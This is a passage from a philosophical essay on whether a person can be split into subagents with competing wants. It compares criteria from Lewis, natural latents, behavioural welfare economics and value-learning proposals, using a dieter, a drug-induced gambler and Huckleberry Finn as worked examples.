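Reflective endorsement seems to favour Huck's conscience, since he judges that his sympathy is leading him astray. But theories of endorsement give different answers once he tears up the letter. Watson would go by what Huck thinks is worth doing, which still appears to be turning Jim in. On Bratman's account, Huck arguably identifies with helping Jim, because he now plans around it. If he reflected with all the facts about Jim and slavery, he might well endorse his sympathy, although someone from his town could think that the wrong books had corrupted him.

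Armstrong's method can protect the sympathy without Huck's approval. If the sympathy has a weight of 6 and his wish to obey the law has a weight of 3, his disapproval would have to weigh more than 3 to reverse the result. But a Huck with a stronger conscience would get a utility function that favoured sending Jim back, and Armstrong accepts results of this kind.

### Where the verdicts agree

The first four rows of the table are about which parts exist, and the last two are about which wants should count. "Evidence" means that observations of patients support the verdict but don't necessarily settle it.

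| Method | Drug-induced gambling | Anorexia nervosa | Huckleberry Finn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest description | Two regimes, with an old or a new gambler equally possible (conjecture) | One part when the illness is severe (conjecture) | Sympathy alone, judging by his actions (conjecture) |
| Separate mechanism | A general system for wanting, not a gambler (some evidence) | No clearly separate part (conjecture) | No separate part for either motive (conjecture) |
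| Stability under intervention | A part that wants several kinds of reward while on the drug (evidence) | Depends on whether the wish outlasts starvation (conjecture) | Sympathy, but not in all company (conjecture from the novel) |
| Evolutionary function | A reward-seeking system that malfunctions (conjecture) | Hunger, and perhaps a misfiring social motive (conjecture) | Friendship and reputation (conjecture) |
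| Reflective endorsement | Off the drug, not the gambling; on it, patients differ (evidence) | Varies between patients and over time (evidence) | Conscience, on Watson's account (conjecture from the novel) |
| Armstrong's method | Gambling counts, less so if the patient disapproves (conjecture) | Thinness counts heavily while the patient prizes it (conjecture) | Sympathy, unless his disapproval is strong enough (conjecture) |

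Separate mechanism and stability tend to agree because both are about causes. If two processes hardly affect each other, it is easier to change one without changing the other, which is why the drug evidence bears on both criteria. The two criteria disagree when a goal persists without machinery of its own, as Huck's sympathy may, or when machinery runs without a goal, as in a habit. Evolutionary function often agrees with separate mechanism too, since selection can build a system for a task only by changing the body. In the case of the gambler, both point to a general system for seeking rewards.

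Reflective endorsement and Armstrong's method usually agree because both rely on what people think of their own wants. They are most likely to disagree about a strong want that the person only mildly disowns, because endorsement rules it out and Armstrong's method only gives it less weight. This makes Armstrong's method safer for Huck and riskier for George. The same treatment of disowned wants can't suit both cases, since discounting them all means siding with Huck's conscience and trusting them means sending George back to the casino.

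Arpaly and Schroeder's test of integration does better on this pair, since George's urge was new and clashed with his other concerns, while Huck's sympathy had grown over a long journey. But the test was meant for assigning praise and blame, and using it to decide whose wants count is risky. In anorexia, a wish to be thin that has organised someone's life for nine years may be far better integrated than a newly revived wish to eat lunch with friends.

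## Whether any one decomposition is the right one

Even if we knew everything about the woman in the kitchen, including every choice she would make, the state of every neuron and everything she would say about herself, two decompositions might fit it all equally well and differ on whether any part of her wants cake most. People who believe there is a fact about which decomposition is right would take such a tie as a sign that we had overlooked a rule for choosing. Others accept that ties can happen and would break them by asking what the description is for. Still others would leave the ties unbroken and act only on what the tied decompositions have in common.

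### Interpreting a person from scratch

In *Radical Interpretation* (1974), the philosopher David Lewis imagined that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl, including what causes what inside him, but nothing about his beliefs, desires or the meaning of his words. Lewis asked how the physical facts settle the rest, and answered that they do so through six principles drawn from common sense.

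| Principle | What it requires of an interpretation |
|---|---|
| Charity | Karl believes and wants roughly what we would if we had lived his life |
| Rationalization | His beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does |
| Truthfulness | He tries to speak truly in his language and expects others to do the same |
| Generativity | A finite and fairly simple set of rules gives the meanings of his sentences |
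| Manifestation | What he is disposed to say normally expresses what he believes |
| Triangle | His beliefs and desires are the same whether we state them in his language or in ours |

Lewis would use Charity and Rationalization to infer Karl's beliefs and desires from all his behaviour, and only then interpret his language. These principles are enough to reject Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed account, in which the woman wants to be ill and usually acts against her own wishes. Armstrong would call the principles normative assumptions and say that we partly define preferences by adopting them. Lewis thinks they are part of what we already mean by "belief" and "desire", so anything that badly violated them would not be a desire.

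The principles are meant for a whole person with one reasonably coherent set of wants. Applying them to each subagent separately would not help us choose between the woman's two pairs. Both pairs satisfy Charity, because most of us understand wanting cake, wanting to be thinner and wanting to go to bed without eating. Both also account for her behaviour exactly. Manifestation might help if it covered desires, since "part of me is dying for cake" would then support the craver. Lewis thought there should be such a principle but did not see how to state it.

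Lewis accepted that some questions about desire have no definite answer. Sometimes no interpretation satisfies all the principles, and different compromises between them give different results. He suggested that the confused desires of a compulsive thief might be an example, and a woman who breaks the same resolution several nights a week could be another. But he refused to accept that two conflicting interpretations could both satisfy every principle perfectly. If anyone proved that the known principles allowed this, he would conclude that we had not yet found all the principles.

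He called this a credo, and it is hard to argue against, because any counterexample can be treated as a reason to look for another principle. It is more convincing for people than for their parts. We share a great many truisms about what people want and how it affects what they do, but hardly any about how many parts a person has or how the parts combine. Lewis also kept specialist science out of the principles because he thought it would change the subject. On his view, a brain scan could be evidence about Karl, but neuroscience could not supply the missing rule for interpreting the scan.

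In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, Lewis (1983) decided that he had been wrong to interpret Karl alone. He compared people to mass-produced calculators in which a certain hardware state means that a particular number is in register 17. If a fault in one calculator stops the state from having its usual effects, we still say that the number is in the register, because that is what the state means in calculators of that model. Similarly, the woman might have a desire because she is in a state that counts as that desire in most people, even if we would never have inferred it from her alone.

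This makes the search for parts more demanding, since a good decomposition would have to work for many people. That requirement might eliminate the saboteur, which needed two other peculiar parts in the woman to cancel its effects. But the dieter, craver, abstainer and snacker are all ordinary enough to be found throughout a population. Lewis also conceded that it may be unclear which population to use for a given person. The woman is a human being, a dieter and a late-night eater, and the best interpretation might differ for each group.

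### When two observers must find the same thing

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) approaches the issue through communication between observers. A *latent* is a hidden quantity that someone uses to explain observations. Two observers, Alice and Bob, might predict the same events using different latents. The paper proves when Alice can be certain that her latents can be worked out from Bob's, whatever his are.

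They assume that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two sets of observations, X₁ and X₂. They also assume *mediation*, which means that each observer's latent explains the whole connection between X₁ and X₂, so anyone who knew the latent would learn nothing more about one set from the other. Alice then has her guarantee if and only if her latent also satisfies *redundancy*, meaning she could work it out from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone. A latent that satisfies both conditions is a *natural latent*.

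Informally, the proof runs as follows. Anything we can learn from both X₁ and X₂ is information they share, and by mediation Bob's latent must contain all shared information. So if Alice's latent is redundant, Bob's must contain it. Conversely, suppose Bob's latent must contain Alice's whichever mediating latent he chooses. He can choose X₁ itself, because someone who already knows X₁ can learn nothing more about it from X₂, so Alice's latent must be computable from X₁. He could also choose X₂, so it must be computable from X₂ as well.

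Temperature is a good example. Once a gas has settled down, any fair-sized portion of it gives almost exactly the same temperature, and if we already know the temperature, knowing the positions of the molecules in one portion is practically no help in predicting those in a distant one. Two physicists with different theories of gases should therefore both have something equivalent to temperature. The conditions need only hold approximately. In another of Wentworth and Lorell's examples, someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000. We can nearly always tell from the second batch whether heads or tails had the majority in the first, with an average uncertainty of only 0.058 bits. The theorem then guarantees that anyone who knew the coin's bias could work out the majority with at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty.

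Natural latents need not exist, however, and the woman's subagents do not seem to be natural latents of her diary. Suppose her habits are steady and we divide 2,000 evenings into two halves. Her overall probabilities for fruit, cake and nothing pass the test, because we can estimate them fairly accurately from either half and they account for whatever the halves have in common. But neither half shows whether she consists of a dieter and a craver or of an abstainer and a snacker. If Alice believes in the dieter and the craver, she therefore has no guarantee that they appear in Bob's model in any form.

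Further assumptions can make the parts natural latents without settling which decomposition is right. Suppose Alice assumes that everyone contains the same dieter with half the weight, and that people differ only in their other part. She can then calculate the woman's craver from either half of the diary, so the craver becomes a natural latent. Bob can make the same assumption about an abstainer and calculate the snacker. If they know each other's assumptions, they can convert the snacker into the craver and back without losing information. But Alice still thinks that some part of the woman wants cake most, and Bob still thinks that no part does. The theorem guarantees that their latents carry the same information, but they can still disagree completely about what anyone wants.

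George, the patient who became a gambler on a Parkinson's drug, is a more promising case. In the invented diary, he gambled on 4 days in the year before the drug and 130 in the year on it. Almost any month would show which regime he was in, since he would usually gamble on no days in a month before the drug and about eleven in a typical month on it. If nothing else connected the months, the regime would be close to a natural latent, and independent observers should discover it. They could still disagree about whether the drug created a gambler or gave more influence to one that already existed.

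A subagent would have to leave several separate traces to meet the conditions itself. The strength of the woman's craving might show in what she buys at noon, how her pulse changes when she smells cake, and how quickly she crosses the kitchen at night. Each trace would need to reveal the craving by itself, and the craving would need to explain everything the traces had in common. The second requirement is hard to meet in a human, because a bad night's sleep could affect all three traces.

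### Different parts for different purposes

Engineers often build a mathematical model of a machine from its recorded inputs and outputs, which is called *system identification*. The records rarely determine a unique set of hidden quantities. For example, we can describe two connected water tanks by the level in each tank, or by the sum of the levels and the difference between them, and both descriptions predict the same flow of water. Someone looking for a leak will prefer the first, while someone who only has to keep enough water in the system may find the second more convenient, so it would be odd to ask which one is right.

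If people are like this, it's fine to use different parts for different jobs. A researcher predicting how often the woman will eat cake next month can use whichever pair is easier to fit. Her therapist may prefer parts that the woman recognises and can think about calmly, and can judge those parts by whether the woman gets better.

Welfare is harder because it is unclear what would count as success. *Behavioral Welfare Economics* (Bernheim 2008) shows how much can depend on the choice. It uses the common model of impatience, in which the value of anything delayed is multiplied by a fixed factor β, and lists five explanations that lead to exactly the same choices. To see how they differ, suppose β is 0.7, ordinary discounting is negligible, and noon, eleven at night and the next morning are successive moments. Eating cake at eleven gives the woman 8 units of pleasure, then 10 units of discomfort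 and regret the next morning. At noon both are in the future, so they count as 5.6 and 7, and she plans to eat nothing. At eleven the pleasure is immediate and counts as 8, while the discomfort and regret still count as 7, so she eats the cake.

| Explanation of her choices | What it implies about the cake |
|---|---|
| One self who cares equally about all times, but is irrationally drawn to whatever is immediate | Eating it is a mistake, because she gives up 10 to get 8 |
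| One self who cares 30% less about each later moment, but is irrationally anxious about distant ones | The noon plan is the mistake, because the cake is really worth 5.6 at noon and its cost only 4.9 |
| A planner who cares equally about all times, bargaining with a doer who cares only about the present | The planner loses 2 and the doer gains 8, so someone has to weigh them |
| A different self for every point at which she might have to decide | The verdict can differ from the one we get by counting a single self at each time |
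| One self who dislikes being tempted | She may be better off with no cake in the house, even on evenings when she would resist it |

Bernheim points out that no test based on choices could distinguish these explanations. He thinks models of inner selves are, for now, best regarded as metaphors. A metaphor can be very useful for prediction, but using one to judge someone's welfare requires taking it more literally than the evidence justifies.

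The main weakness of choosing a decomposition by its purpose is that we can't always check whether it serves that purpose. We can check whether it predicts well and, up to a point, whether it helps in therapy. But to check whether it leads to good advice about the cake, we would already need to know whether eating the cake is good for her. Different purposes can also bear on the same decision. If the therapist's decomposition implies that locking the larder will make matters worse and the doctor's implies the opposite, the husband must still decide whether to lock it.

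### Acting on what the explanations share

Lewis considered what to say if several interpretations tied for best. We could credit Karl only with the attitudes that all of them assign to him or, "more daringly", with every attitude that any of them assigns to him. The daring option would let us say that the woman has a part that wants cake most without denying the account on which she has no such part. Some economists have proposed something closer to the cautious option.

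Green and Hojman model a person as a set of inner preferences, and their welfare judgements allow for every such set that could explain the person's choices. In their model, each option gets points from each preference according to its rank, with more influential preferences counting for more, and the person chooses the option with the highest total. With only two options, this amounts to majority rule. If someone always takes fruit over cake, then most of their inner preferences, by weight, favour fruit, but a minority may favour cake.

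Green and Hojman's view therefore supports only a surprisingly weak conclusion about a person who always chooses fruit over cake. As Bernheim explains it, fruit may be better by every one of the person's inner standards, but cake cannot be better by all of them. We still cannot conclude that fruit is better overall, because the outvoted preference for cake might be much stronger, or might matter more to the person's wellbeing than to their choices.

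Assuming a particular rule for combining a person's inner preferences seldom limits which patterns of choice they can explain. *Monotonic Aggregation of Preferences and the Rationalization of Choice Functions* (Green and Hojman, 2015) studies rules with one reasonable property: raising the chosen option in some of the inner rankings cannot make it lose. The paper proves that almost every such rule can produce any pattern of choices, given suitable inner preferences. Allowing only two preferences rules out more patterns. With three options, two preferences can explain someone who is drawn to the middle option, but not someone who prefers fruit to nothing, nothing to cake, and cake to fruit.

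A limit of two subagents does not help us choose between the woman's decompositions for ordinary evenings, because both have two. We can still look for comparisons on which the subagents agree, counting indifference as agreement.

| Comparison | Dieter and craver | Abstainer and snacker |
|---|---|---|
| Fruit or cake | They disagree | Fruit is better |
| Cake or nothing | Cake is better | They disagree |
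| Fruit or nothing | They disagree | They disagree |

Each pair settles a different comparison, so the two pairs share no verdict. Considering more decompositions could not produce a shared verdict, since it would have to hold in all of them, including these two.

All the decompositions give the same average gain from swapping cake for fruit if we measure each subagent's utility by the logarithm of its probabilities and weight the subagents by their influence on her behaviour. The swap raises the dieter's utility by 2.08 and lowers the craver's by 1.06, an average gain of 0.51. It leaves the abstainer's utility unchanged and raises the snacker's by 1.02, which also averages 0.51. But the method guarantees this agreement, because the average only restates the fact that she chooses fruit more often than cake. Weighting by influence also assumes that a part with more influence matters more,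 and a compulsive hand-washer would have good reason to reject that assumption.

Bernheim and Rangel avoid the inner preferences altogether. Their *unambiguous choice relation* ranks x above y if the person never chooses y when x is available. This relation cannot contain a cycle. If it ranked fruit above having nothing, having nothing above cake, and cake above fruit, the woman could not choose any of the three when all were on offer, and we know that she chooses something. The relation also never ranks anything on a menu above an option that the person would choose from that menu, and every other relation with this property makes fewer comparisons.

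Even this relation leaves all three options unranked for the woman at home, because she sometimes takes fruit, sometimes cake and sometimes nothing when all three are available. Her habits are firmer in the example where she took cake over fruit at a friend's house. There she took fruit from the full menu and when the choice was fruit or nothing, and took nothing when the choice was cake or nothing. Bernheim and Rangel use an example with the same pattern, and their relation puts fruit above nothing and nothing above cake, but leaves fruit and cake unranked.

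Green and Hojman's selves could not all agree on any of these comparisons. If they all preferred fruit to nothing, no self could prefer both nothing to cake and cake to fruit. But her choices between pairs imply that a majority of selves holds each of those preferences, and two majorities must overlap, so at least one self must hold both. The same argument works for the other comparisons. Bernheim and Rangel can therefore say more about her than Green and Hojman can, because they do not have to allow for outvoted selves.

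The two approaches coincide in some cases. Suppose the woman could face any menu at noon or at eleven at night, and she chooses consistently at each hour. Bernheim and Rangel prove that x is then above y exactly when her noon self and her eleven o'clock self would both prefer x to y. We can talk of two selves without believing that her brain contains them.

Even if the comparison is left unsettled, the husband still has to either lock the larder or leave it unlocked. Bernheim and Rangel would let him disregard some of his wife's choices if he had good reason to think she was confused or manipulated when she made them. That could settle the matter, but people who disagree about her parts would probably also disagree about which choices to disregard.

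The husband might do better to stop asking what his wife prefers. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, so preferences are a poor foundation for deciding how an AI system should treat them. It proposes that an assistant should instead meet standards that suit its role and that the people affected could agree on. The husband has a role too, and he has promised to keep the larder locked. He can keep that promise without a theory of his wife's subagents, though they would be wise to agree in advance whether she can release him from it at eleven o'clock.

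### The rational person inside

Behavioural economists, by contrast, have often used a method that favours one subagent. They treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to reconstruct what the person would have chosen without those mistakes. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that this method implicitly divides a person into an inner rational agent, which has consistent preferences and whose judgement has authority, and a psychological shell that stops the inner agent from getting what it wants. The psychology in these accounts concerns only the shell, and nobody explains how the inner agent thinks or why we should believe it exists.

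Their main objection is that inconsistency does not show which choice was the mistake. In one experiment, students given a coffee mug typically wanted $7.12 to sell it, while others choosing between a mug and money typically valued the mug at $3.12. It is hard to see why owning a mug for a few minutes should double its value, but that doesn't show whether the higher price is too high or the lower one too low.

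Another of their examples closely resembles the woman's situation. Workers chose a free snack for delivery a week later, some after lunch and others late in the afternoon, when they were probably hungrier. The late-afternoon group was more likely to pick something unhealthy, even when the snack would arrive at the same time of day. The time at which someone fills in a form seems a bad reason to want a Mars bar next week, but it doesn't follow that they really wanted the apple.

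Infante and colleagues accept that some mistakes are uncontroversial. When energy companies sell an identical product at different prices, we can safely assume customers want to pay less. The woman's choice between cake and fruit is different, because there is no independent ranking to check it against. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, two of the best-known defenders of this approach, describe bad decisions as ones people would not make if they had full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. The last condition comes close to assuming the answer. If self-control means doing what the dieter wants, a woman with complete self-control will turn down the cake.

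The objection applies to a husband who says that by locking the larder he is helping the real woman against something that merely happens to her, unless he can explain why the dieter is the real one. It does not apply to someone who believes in both the dieter and the craver but gives neither any authority. Infante and colleagues contrast the husband with a parent who limits a small child's chocolate. The parent can admit to overruling a real desire instead of pretending that it is a mistake.

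### Modelling people as they want to be modelled

Perhaps the woman should have a say in how other people describe her. Charlie Steiner's *Goodhart: Endgame* proposes something like this for AI systems that have to learn what people value. Steiner denies that a person has one set of true values, since even complete knowledge of their brain would allow different accounts of what they want. An AI has to use one or more of these accounts, and Steiner thinks it should choose by learning how people want to be modelled.

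This gives the person's opinion a larger role than Armstrong does, because that opinion would influence what counts as a preference and not only how much weight each preference gets.

The proposal is circular, because finding out how the woman wants to be modelled already requires a model of what she wants. Suppose we start with the dieter and the craver, and treat what she says in a calm moment as the dieter's considered view. She says that she wants to be seen as someone troubled by a craving, which confirms the model. If we had started with a part that dislikes eating late and a part that enjoys a snack, we might have taken the same remark as exaggeration and trusted her cheerful reports of midnight feasts instead, which could have confirmed that model too.

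Steiner admits that the proposal is self-referential but considers this acceptable, arguing that people can want others to reason about them in a particular way and that this wish needs no deeper justification. The aim is also modest, because if there are no true values, an AI cannot fail by missing them. It only has to end up somewhere among the values that we could reasonably attribute to the person.

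This is a fair defence as long as the different starting points lead to similar treatment. It also doesn't oblige anyone to accept whatever a person says about herself, because Steiner thinks outside observers should give weight to a person's own story only when impersonal facts support it. A severely ill patient with anorexia might want her doctors to see her as a single agent who simply values thinness. If she has also told them that she is at war with herself, they have a reason to doubt that description.

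Steiner lists several practical problems as unsolved. One is how to turn what people say about being modelled into changes in the model. If the woman asks her husband to stop treating her as a problem to be managed, it isn't obvious which number in a table of subagents he should change. Steiner also advises an AI to avoid pushing the world into strange situations where reasonable models of us disagree. That may be good advice about redesigning the galaxy, but reasonable models of the woman already disagree in ordinary situations at home.

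### Are there agents inside a person at all?

Some sceptics think it isn't useful to describe a human mind as several agents, however we divide it. On their view, a mind has many processes and wants, but few of these plan, learn or respond to one another as agents do. We could also describe a thermostat with several models and call the way they fit together a negotiation, but we wouldn't learn anything about thermostats by doing so.

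Bernheim notes that someone who chooses by working through a checklist can be consistent enough for an economist to describe them as pursuing a single goal. If a woman choosing a snack asks whether it is vegetarian, then whether it is in the fridge, and then whether she had it yesterday, we could invent a subagent for each question, but these subagents would add nothing to the checklist.

Even a single agent would hide the biscuits from herself, or promise herself a trip to the cinema if she went a week without cake, if she expected to be tempted. Believers in subagents can point out that this behaviour looks more like dealings between people, but better evidence would be a deal that both parts seemed to keep. Suppose the woman allows herself cake on Saturdays and finds the other evenings easy. If she then cancels one Saturday's cake and the cravings return all week, even after an equally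 enjoyable substitute, it would start to look as if one part had stopped cooperating because the other broke its word. A sceptic could still explain this as disappointment, so one bad week would not be enough.

We could learn more by giving several teams the same people's diaries, recordings and interviews. Without consulting one another, the teams would report which parts they found and when each was active. Wentworth and Lorell's conditions suggest two checks. First, we could check whether a team finds the same parts in the first half of a person's records as in the second. Second, we could check whether we can work out one team's parts from another's and, if so, whether the matching parts want the same things. Alice and Bob would fail only on whether the matching parts want the same things. Ambrus and Rozen stress the importance of reliable information about the number of selves, and teams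 that agreed on the number would provide some.

We could also use learning systems as observers, since we can train many of them on the same person from different random starting points. Wentworth and Lorell think that different learners often converge on similar concepts in practice. They point out that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, which they could not do unless they already divided the world much as their parents do. They also note that different neural networks seem to develop similar internal representations. But most of this evidence concerns concepts for things in the world rather than parts of a mind. The tiny network trained to compute XOR had tens of thousands of workable explanations, and a brain could be as ambiguous.

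The work on thirsty mice in a maze is the closest thing to such a test so far. The separate teams agreed fairly well about what the mice did but less well about what the mice wanted, such as whether a mouse returning to the entrance was heading home or just tired.

Agreement between observers is also weak evidence if they have all learned the same theory. Ten therapists trained in Internal Family Systems might all find a manager and a firefighter in the woman because they were taught to expect both. Agreement would be much stronger evidence if a therapist who had never heard of the method, a neuroscientist and a program trained only on her behaviour all identified the same two parts, and all predicted that she would switch to fruit when a drug weakened one of them.
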